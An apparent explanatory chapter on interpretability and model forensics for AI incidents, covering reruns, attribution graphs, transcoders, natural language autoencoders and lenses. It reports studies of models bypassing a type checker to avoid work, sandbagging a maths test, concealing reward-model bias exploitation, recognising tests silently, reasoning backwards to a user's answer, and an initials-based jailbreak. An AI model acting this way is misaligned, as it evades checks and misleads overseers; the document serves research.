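### Editing one element and comparing rates

The stock agent's folder held six documents. The investigators can remove them one at a time and rerun the agent from just after step 2,600. Removing a two-year-old recall notice lowers the cancellation rate from 70% to 6%. If these are the true rates, 50 reruns per condition would most likely give the following results.

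| Where the reruns start | True rate | Most likely count in 50 | Approximate 95% interval from that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent opens the folder | 5% | 2 | 1–13% |
| After it opens the folder | 70% | 35 | 56–81% |
| After it opens the folder, with the notice removed | 6% | 3 | 2–16% |

The effect of the notice is clear, because the difference of 64 percentage points has a margin of error of only about 14 points. But the investigators can't tell whether the other five documents had a small effect, since the margin of error for comparing 5% with 6% is about 9 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take roughly 4,000 reruns per condition. Testing many edits also increases the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 edits that do nothing will produce one false alarm on average, so the investigators should repeat any promising result with fresh reruns.

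These rates describe what tends to happen in this situation, but the chain wants to know what happened on one night. If the notice never prevents a cancellation, (70 − 6) / 70, or about 91%, of cancellations with the notice present would not have happened without it. The investigators cannot determine whether this cancellation was one of the other 9%.

AI agents can do much of this work. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one model investigates another. Each investigation uses 5 to 15 edits and costs $1–2. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A code comment explaining what the inputs really did barely helped, and the error remained in about 73% of responses.

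The researchers also tested whether three tools that read activations could help a model predict the effect of an edit. The model predicted no better with any of them than it did from the transcript alone. This is a good reason to try edits first, although an edit to the prompt could explain every behaviour in the test. The tools may be more useful where no clean edit exists, for example when investigators suspect that a model recognised a test but the transcript doesn't show it.

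Causes can also interact. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding pitch and gave it a legal review showing that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model warned investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content cut this to 35%, and only a combination of edits brought it down to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once several other motives were removed, so an investigator who tested each element separately would have dismissed the country as irrelevant.

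Edits can make the situation artificial too. If the stock agent's file index lists six documents and one is missing, the gap may make the agent cautious. Replacing the document with a harmless letter of similar length would be better than removing it. Aditya and Gerson similarly replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and the warnings stopped.

Editing the model's own reasoning is riskier. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test that replaces a statement with its opposite and treats the statement as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. But Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect, while similar sentences that the model produced during resampling cut the blackmail rate by up to 100%. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit their own reasoning, so the answer can stay the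 same after a reversal even if the original statement influenced it.

### Telling a mistake from misalignment

Investigators may know which document triggered an act and still not know whether the model understood that the act was wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls an act misaligned if the model knew it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. A stock agent that misread the date on the recall notice made a mistake, and requiring approval for cancellations would probably prevent another. But an agent that knew the chain wanted the medicine and cancelled anyway might look for a way around the approval step.

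*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper from the same researchers, develops methods for telling the two apart, which they also call model forensics. They built six environments in which models acting as agents do something concerning. Their protocol is to read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then test them, mainly by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they judge an explanation by whether independent experiments agree on it.

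In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type checker to a software library and commit a small file. The library already contained many type errors, which blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs the model worked around the checker without fixing them. Its reasoning included complaints about how much work fixing the errors would take. If the model was avoiding effort, it should have worked around the checker less often when there were fewer errors, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model had a real tendency to avoid effort.

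They then tested whether the model believed it was acting against the user's wishes. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and expected it to pick a narrow review more often after a workaround if it had something to hide. It never did. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence of innocence, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal it.

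*Model Incrimination* also finds that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. More broadly, it concludes that reading the model's reasoning and changing its environment are highly effective. The researchers' post lists ten cases, from this and other work, in which alarming behaviour had an apparently benign cause. In one, DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test because it often took documentation about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to do badly. These cases are a good reason not to infer intent from a bad act, but the researchers chose them to make that point, so they don't show how often such behaviour is benign.

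The six environments are practice cases, and a real incident could be much harder. A capable model that meant harm would probably act where an innocent explanation was available. The protocol also relies on the model's readable reasoning for ideas about what to test. If future models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will need another source of hypotheses.

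## Tracing how the output was computed

If investigators can't form a good hypothesis from transcripts and reruns, they can look for one in the forward pass that produced the token. An attribution graph, like the one for the Dallas prompt, links the prompt's tokens to the scores of possible next tokens through the features that were active in between. In the pharmacy case, investigators would run the model on the recorded text up to the dose and trace what raised the score of "5".

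### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that several other groups have since reimplemented. Besides attention layers, a language model has multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which use many artificial neurons to process the information at each token position. Single neurons, like single numbers in an activation, are hard to interpret.

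The researchers therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of every MLP layer using features instead of neurons. The features in each layer read the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ)).

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, W_enc(ℓ) is a table of learned weights, and a(ℓ) lists how strongly each feature is active. The JumpReLU function sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The features then contribute to the output of their own MLP layer and of every later one:

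ŷ(ℓ) = sum over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) × a(k),

where ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ and W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the learned weights from features in layer k. Training penalises inaccurate estimates and also penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

Next, the researchers replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder's estimates to build a replacement model. In 2025, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model had the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model whose top token differs from the original's on half of the test prompts can't explain an incident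 by itself.

Investigators therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, subtract each MLP estimate from the true output, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, and the normalisation factors, which rescale the activations, at their values from the original run. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same scores as the original on this prompt. The corrections force that match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way, and investigators still have to test the explanation by intervening on the original.

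With those parts fixed, the contribution of one feature to another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t).

The source feature is s, the target is t, and a_s is the strength of the source. The weight w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t, totalled over every direct route and every route through the frozen attention patterns. The result, A(s→t), is the number on the graph's arrow from s to t. Prompt tokens and error terms can also be sources. The target's total input and its strength are then

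h_t = sum over s of A(s→t), and a_t = JumpReLU(h_t).

### A feature with three inputs

Suppose the pharmacy's investigators find a feature that raises the score of "5", and that it has three inputs.

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Customary teaspoon dose" feature | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Dose under 1 mL" feature | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Error term | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

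The two features contribute a net 0.3, and the error term contributes the other 0.5, so about 63% of the net value is unexplained. The investigators cannot trace this part further back because error terms have no incoming arrows.

If they remove the teaspoon feature, the target's input should fall from 0.8 to 0.2. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, the target would switch off and stop contributing to the score of "5". With a threshold of 0.1, it would stay on at a quarter of its former strength. Both predictions assume that the error term stays at 0.5. In the original model, removing the feature may also change whatever the error term stands for, and then the predictions would be wrong.

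The usual measure of a graph's quality is the completeness score, which Ameisen and colleagues calculate from the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. That would make this example look better than it is, because the features account for 0.9 of a total of 1.4, or about 64%, but only 37% of the net value. One of the researchers' sample graphs scored 80%. That score is useful for comparing graphs, but it doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of why the model chose the token.

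Error terms can also dominate a graph. The same researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with garbled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder performed poorly because the text was so unlike its usual input. This limitation matters for incident investigations because strange inputs cause some of the incidents that people most want explained.

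The investigators also need to explain why "5" scored higher than "0", and some features raise both scores. A feature for "about to write a number" might add 3 to each. Because contributions to a score add up, the investigators can subtract each source's contribution to "0" from its contribution to "5", which leaves zero for this feature. Lindsey and colleagues found that a large share of the active features on a typical prompt have such obvious roles. In their arithmetic examples, many features reflected only that the prompt involved numbers.

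### Pruning and naming

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues first convert the contributions to each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs. They multiply the shares along each path to the output and add up the paths, which gives every node an influence score. They then keep the most influential nodes. In 2025 their default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. For one prompt, in which the model completed an acronym, different settings gave these results:

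| Influence retained | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

An investigator could present the 27-node graph on one page, but it would leave out much more of the computation than the larger graph does. Anyone who receives such a diagram should also receive the setting that produced it and, ideally, the larger graph.

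People then name the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them most, and combine features with similar roles into groups. Grouping is necessary because features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. In one set of 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all 12. The pharmacy's "say 5" feature would probably be a group of features too.

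The name given to a feature can be wrong. In a study of two-digit addition, researchers checked each feature against all 10,000 possible problems and found that they had made many mistakes when naming features from sample texts alone. For example, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible question about medicines, so a similar mistake about a "teaspoon" feature would be harder to catch. The investigators could at least check whether the feature responds to 5 mL doses in general, to household measures, or just to the digit 5.

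### Why a model invented a citation

Lindsey and colleagues traced an error that resembles several real incidents. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The guess was reasonable, since Karpathy is known for work in that field, but the researchers wanted to know why the model had guessed at all. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

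The explanation came from an easier pair of prompts. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about "Michael Batkin", it output an apology and a statement that it had no record of such a person. In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthened the "can't answer" features. In the Jordan graph, "known answer" features suppressed both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, which allowed the model to answer.

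Several of those "known answer" features were also active in the Karpathy prompt, although more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. The familiar name probably switched off the default refusal even though the model had no reliable answer.

This account covers only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and some had unexpected results. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt, for instance, did not make the model decline. The account explains why the model answered but does little to explain why it chose that particular paper.

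The researchers could not have relied on the Karpathy graph alone, because by default a graph includes only active features and so omits any feature that would normally have prevented the error but was switched off. They found the relevant features by comparing prompts the model answered with prompts it refused. The pharmacy's investigators would also need a comparison, such as a similar question to which the assistant gives the right dose or tells the technician to check with a pharmacist.

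Investigators might also learn a good deal from the comparison without using a graph. Asking the model for papers by 100 researchers of varying fame would probably show whether false citations are more common for familiar names. The graph adds a specific hypothesis about how familiarity leads to the error, and it shows which features to suppress to test that hypothesis.

Some graphs do not show how the model arrived at its output. Lindsey and colleagues described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked the model which one question it would ask him. It chose to ask about chest pain, which helps to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. The graph included features for both conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed one against the other. Only about a quarter of the team's prompts gave satisfying insight,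 so a published case is a poor guide to what an investigator can expect from an arbitrary incident.

### Why the model copied one word and not another

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain why the model copied one word and not another, which matters for errors like the pharmacy's. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model had copied that word. If the pharmacy's assistant dropped a zero, the graph might trace the "5" on the label to the "5" in the leaflet's "0.5 mL". The investigators could have guessed that without the graph, and they would still not know why the model left out the "0".

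Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to fill this gap. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head scores every available position by comparing its contents with those of the current position. The researchers split this score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = sum over i and j of q_i × k_j × m(i, j) + remainder,

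where q_i is the strength of feature i at the current position, k_j is the strength of feature j at the position the head is scoring, and m(i, j) measures how strongly the head responds to that pair. The remainder contains fixed biases and errors. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers list the largest first.

In the "Aunt Sally" passage, the heads that carried "Sally" forward responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from those heads' comparisons made the model predict common names for aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the right option, but error terms hid part of how the model identified that option as correct.

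The pharmacy's investigators could use this method to compare the scores for the leaflet's "0" and "5". They would have to look at both, because a higher score for one position reduces the head's attention to the others, and the method doesn't automatically identify what caused a reduction.

The researchers also looked at how the model judges whether a statement is true. When they asked whether a banana is yellow, they found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the right colour and then compared it with the colour in the question. Some attention heads responded when the fruit and the colour matched, and others when they did not. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. If the technician had asked the assistant whether 5 mL was correct, it might have made a similar rough check without recalculating the dose.

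Explaining attention makes other parts of the graph less exact. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a contribution that crosses five layers can pass through one head or bypass them all at each layer, so there are 33⁵ (about 39 million) possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid tracking every route by measuring features at every layer with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features and rebuilds the same activation from them, while a transcoder predicts the output of an MLP layer. When sparse autoencoders replace transcoders, contributions through MLP layers are no longer simple products, and the calculated values may be accurate only for inputs very close to the original prompt.

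*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few components that people can interpret. The head gives two positions a high score when their features line up within one of these components.

### Open tools and automated reading

Outsiders can now produce attribution graphs for some models. In May 2025, Anthropic released a software library and a website, run by Neuronpedia, where users can generate graphs without running any software (Anthropic, 2025). Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there, according to a joint review by researchers from five organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues). The library supported small open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In the Gemma model, researchers again found the route from Dallas to Texas to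 Austin, along with more direct routes.

The pharmacy chain could not use open tools to trace a closed model, because the tools need the model's weights and a transcoder trained for that model. The chain could ask a small open model the same question, but even if that model made the same mistake, it might have done so for a different reason. If the provider had customised its model with an adapter, a transcoder trained on the base model would probably fit less well and leave larger error terms.

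Wider use has also revealed problems with how transcoders represent numbers. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence that models store numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry-like operations. Attribution graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. The review suggests that transcoders can split a smooth structure into many separate features. A graph could therefore predict the model's answer on each prompt and still misrepresent how the model handles doses in general.

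Reading the graphs is still slow. According to Anthropic, understanding one took a few hours of human effort in 2025, even for prompts of only tens of words. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method they tested could produce all the groupings they needed. The joint review lists as open questions how well language models can interpret a graph and whether they can design the experiments to check it. If they can do both, an investigator could have time to trace many tokens. The investigator would still need those experiments, because a language model could give a plausible name to almost any group of features, including one that had no effect on the output.

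### Long answers and agent runs

An attribution graph covers the choice of one token. Tokens the model wrote earlier appear in the graph as inputs, just as the user's words do. The graph for the stock agent's cancellation might therefore end at the text of its earlier plan. Explaining why the agent wrote that plan would take more graphs, which might end at a supplier's document or an even earlier note.

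In a case from Lindsey and colleagues, the model's computation changed within a few sentences. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase whose initials spelled "bomb", and told it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to comply, and refused in its second sentence. The graph for "bomb" suggested that the model had assembled the word letter by letter without representing its meaning, so nothing had prompted a refusal. Graphs for the next few words showed mainly copying and grammar. In the graph for "However", which began the refusal, features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence.

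No single graph explains the whole answer. The first accounts for the model's delay in recognising the request, and the last suggests why the refusal came at a sentence boundary. The researchers could test the last explanation without looking inside the model. When they told it to use no punctuation, the trick became somewhat more effective.

The same example shows how freezing the attention patterns can mislead an investigator. When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, the model kept complying. An investigator who ran only the first experiment would have concluded that these features affected how the model worded its refusal but not whether it refused.

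Tracing one well-chosen token can still reveal something about a longer answer. The same team gave the model a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a user had calculated the final answer as 4. The model could not work out the cosine directly. The graph indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to write 0.8 for the cosine, but its written reasoning presented this as an ordinary calculation. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. This second experiment is strong evidence by itself and required no access to the model's internals. The graph added the intermediate step but could not show why the model had attended to the user's answer.

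Tracing every token of an agent's run would be impractical with these methods. At 235 active features per token, a transcript of 100,000 tokens would have about 23.5 million active features. The software runs a calculation backwards through the model to find the arrows leading into each feature, so a full graph takes more computation as the number of active features rises. Ameisen and colleagues can limit the work by exploring only the most influential features, starting from the output. The joint review also left open whether graphs can be extended to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

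Researchers have made more progress on long texts by tracing influence between passages instead of features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the term "attribution graph" for a different kind of diagram, which links each generated piece of text to the prompt and to earlier pieces. The influences on each piece add up to 1. Suppose the stock agent's plan accounts for 0.8 of the influence on the cancellation, and the old recall notice accounts for 0.7 of the influence on the plan. The notice's share through the plan is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The paper reports that these scores reflect the context's influence more faithfully than those from existing methods, with average gains of up to 40%. But because the shares can't be negative, they can't show that a document made the cancellation less likely.

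*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduces FlashTrace, a faster method for this kind of analysis. FlashTrace analyses a whole span of text at once, which cuts the computation from hours to seconds, and traces influence back through the model's reasoning to the original input. For the stock agent, investigators could use it to shortlist documents, then confirm the important ones with reruns and build feature-level graphs for only one or two tokens.

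### Estimating a feature's effect without a graph

Other ways to connect features to an output take less work. The simplest, direct logit attribution, measures how much each component adds directly to a token's score. It needs no transcoder, but it misses effects that pass through later steps. In the Dallas example, it would not show that the Dallas features contributed to the output partly by activating the Texas features.

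OpenAI researchers used an intermediate method to study harmful and flattering answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, take the features from a sparse autoencoder at one middle layer and estimate what would happen if each had its average value instead. Testing them individually would need a separate run for each of about 2 million features. They use an approximation:

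δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction, the pattern of numbers that represents it. The gradient g describes how a small change in the activation would affect the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. A large positive δ means the feature was unusually active and that this made the answer more likely. One backward calculation gives g for every feature.

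The researchers generate pairs of answers to the same prompts, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and look for the features whose δ differs most between them. In their first study, they trained a model to give inaccurate health information, which also made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Across 35 pairs of answers, the features that differed most were associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". The second study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

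They tested the top 100 features from each study by strengthening or weakening them and grading new answers. More of these features changed the behaviour than did features chosen because their activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The same feature, which responded to dramatic and angry political writing, came first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. Internal analysis can therefore reveal a link between two problems that few people would have guessed from the transcripts, although the experiments don't show that the feature was decisive in any particular answer.

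The approximation can greatly underestimate a feature's effect when the model is nearly certain of its output. A small change in the scores then hardly affects the loss, and the approximation assumes that a large change has a proportional effect. In the pharmacy case, suppose the score of "5" was 5 points above that of "0", all other tokens had negligible probability, and the teaspoon feature was responsible for the whole gap. Setting the feature to its average would cut the probability of "5" from 99.3% to 50%, but the approximation predicts a fall to only about 96%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge the general problem and point to more elaborate methods that reduce it.

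Comparing two answers also helps here, because the logarithm of the odds of "5" against "0" is the gap between their scores, which doesn't flatten out as the model becomes certain. If the investigators calculate δ for both digits and take the difference, they recover the full 5 points, provided the feature affects the scores in proportion to its strength.

The stock agent's reruns could supply the pairs for this method. Of 50 runs started from the same input just after step 2,600, about 35 would end in a cancellation and 15 would not. Comparing them would suggest which features in that input favoured cancelling, but it would not show the steps from those features to the decision, because the method examines only one layer. Averaging over the pairs makes the estimate less noisy, but like the rerun rates, the estimate describes the typical cancellation rather than the one under investigation.

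## Reading what the model represented at the time

Investigators can also examine what information an activation contained, without tracing how the model computed it, which is what an attribution graph is for. In the pharmacy case, they might check whether the model was representing the leaflet's 0.5 mL, a teaspoon dose or the danger of an overdose when it wrote the "5". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a few short paragraphs, the template lens produces a ranked list of words, and a probe produces a single score.

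All these methods read the activation at one token, so the choice of token matters. The model chose the "5" in a forward pass that ended at the token before it. It computed the activation at the "5" only after choosing the digit, so a sign of danger there could have influenced the words that followed, but not the digit.

### Turning an activation into a description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models, starting each time from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe the activation,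 and the activation takes the place of one token. The prompt does not include the original text.

Training reduces the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

Here h is the activation, z is the description, AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

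FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstructor learns by comparing its estimates with the true activations. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making a description more likely if it led to an accurate reconstruction.

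Without further preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about". This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. However, the NLA learned to describe activations from another model's guesses, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

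They tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could predict what the activation contained, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the conversation. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA rose from 83% to 86%. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide to which model's descriptions are more informative.

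The researchers point out that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests therefore can't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond what is in the transcript. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether any method of this kind does. If an NLA described the pharmacy model's activation as "dosing of an infant heart medicine", investigators would learn nothing new. They would learn more if it mentioned teaspoons, which appear nowhere in the technician's question.

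### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from false sentences

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, fluent details that are not in what they describe. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about input texts, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

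The training objective helps explain this, because it scores the description as a whole. Suppose the verbalizer reads the activation just before the "5" and writes three true sentences about the medicine, the infant and the coming number, which give an FVE of 0.70. It then adds that the leaflet warns against exceeding 0.5 mL, and the FVE rises to 0.71. If the leaflet contains no such warning, the added sentence is false, but training still rewards it because its words about danger and small doses improved the reconstruction.

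Training the two models together can also keep an error from lowering the score. If the verbalizer names the same king whenever a text concerns a particular dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat that name as a sign of the dynasty in general.

The researchers tested whether the two models had developed a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that it relies on the ordinary meaning of the text. This test does not measure accuracy, because a false description is still false after translation. Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, lowered the FVE substantially, so those claims had apparently been helping the reconstruction even though they could not all be true.

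General themes were correct more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the input, which they could check against the text. Nobody can check a sentence such as "the model recognises that the dose is unsafe" this way. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so if the pharmacy model's activation encoded only "infant", "heart medicine" and "5 mL", the verbalizer might infer the danger itself and attribute that inference to the model. Investigators could run the NLA on a similar question about a medicine for which 5 mL is the correct infant dose. If the description still mentioned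 danger, such a mention would not be evidence that the model had recognised this overdose.

### What NLAs found in audits

Despite these problems, an NLA helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, the model switched to Russian. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian long before the switch, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

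They examined five such conversations, each with a different language, and in each found early references to the language the model later used. This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they then found such examples. The finding is persuasive because they confirmed it in the training data, so it doesn't depend on any one description being accurate.

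In another case from the same audit, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account. The model had calculated 491 before it called the tool, and it attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's.

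The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without writing that it did. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the share of transcripts flagged.

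The researchers use these rates only to compare conditions, partly because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on the number of tokens. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, 4.9% of transcripts would have at least one false mention among 50 descriptions (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With 4,000 descriptions, the figure would be 98%. An investigator who searched the descriptions of a long transcript for one incriminating sentence would therefore probably find one, whatever the model had represented.

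Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden flaw. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a fictional academic paper about 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model had knowledge of the biases it was exploiting.

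Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which had been crucial in earlier work. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and it did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, where the fictional paper was easy to find. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. If the output of an NLA for the pharmacy's model never mentioned teaspoons, the investigators might have chosen the wrong layer.

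### Comparing an activation with the words that usually follow

The template lens gives each word on a fixed list a score, based on how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before that word. It can't invent a story, since it produces no sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a version with about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before the word would naturally appear and never used it earlier. The researchers ran the model on these passages, averaged its activations at the final position, and calculated a template:

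t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (μ_w − μ).

Here μ_w is the average activation before word w, μ is the average over all the words, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. The word's score is t_w · h, where h is the activation under investigation.

Dividing by the variation stops numbers that fluctuate in every text from dominating the score. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which varied independently with variances of 100 and 1, and both were 2 higher than average before "overdose". Dividing each difference by its variance would give the template (0.02, 2), so the steadier number would get 100 times the weight.

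The preparation takes a few hundred forward passes per word, and the lens can score only words that someone put on the list. The lens also makes mistakes. A few words scored highly in many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, so the researchers removed them. In the final layer, where the model is about to output a word, that word was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time.

A high score can also reflect the subject of the text. Passages that lead up to "overdose" tend to be about medicines, hospitals and poisoning, and so are many questions to a pharmacy's assistant. The leaflet might also contain a section on overdoses. The investigators would need to compare the score with scores from similar questions that the assistant answered correctly. If "overdose" scored just as highly on those questions, its high score would do little to explain the wrong label.

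Low scores are weak evidence that a concept was absent. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested five open models on 2,400 prompts that each depended on an unstated concept, such as "black hole" in a prompt whose answer is "event horizon". The template lens ranked the concept in its top ten for an average of 21.7% of prompts. Two versions of the paper's own method, in which the model proposes candidate phrases, reached 36.6% and 54.5%.

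A model can use information that a lens doesn't show. The workspace paper tested this with the Jacobian lens, a related method that estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say later. When the researchers asked a model to continue a passage with British spelling, it correctly wrote "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the lens's readings. The name appeared at several positions when they asked the model to identify the dialect.

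The same paper contains an example close to the pharmacy case. The researchers extended the template lens by training a model to propose whole phrases, a method they call the oracle lens. They applied it to a conversation about an overdose of acetaminophen, a common painkiller. At the first word of the user's follow-up message, before the assistant had replied, the lens's output included "this dosage be toxic". The reconstructor stays fixed while the model that proposes phrases is trained, so the researchers expect fewer confabulations than from an NLA, but less accurate reconstruction.

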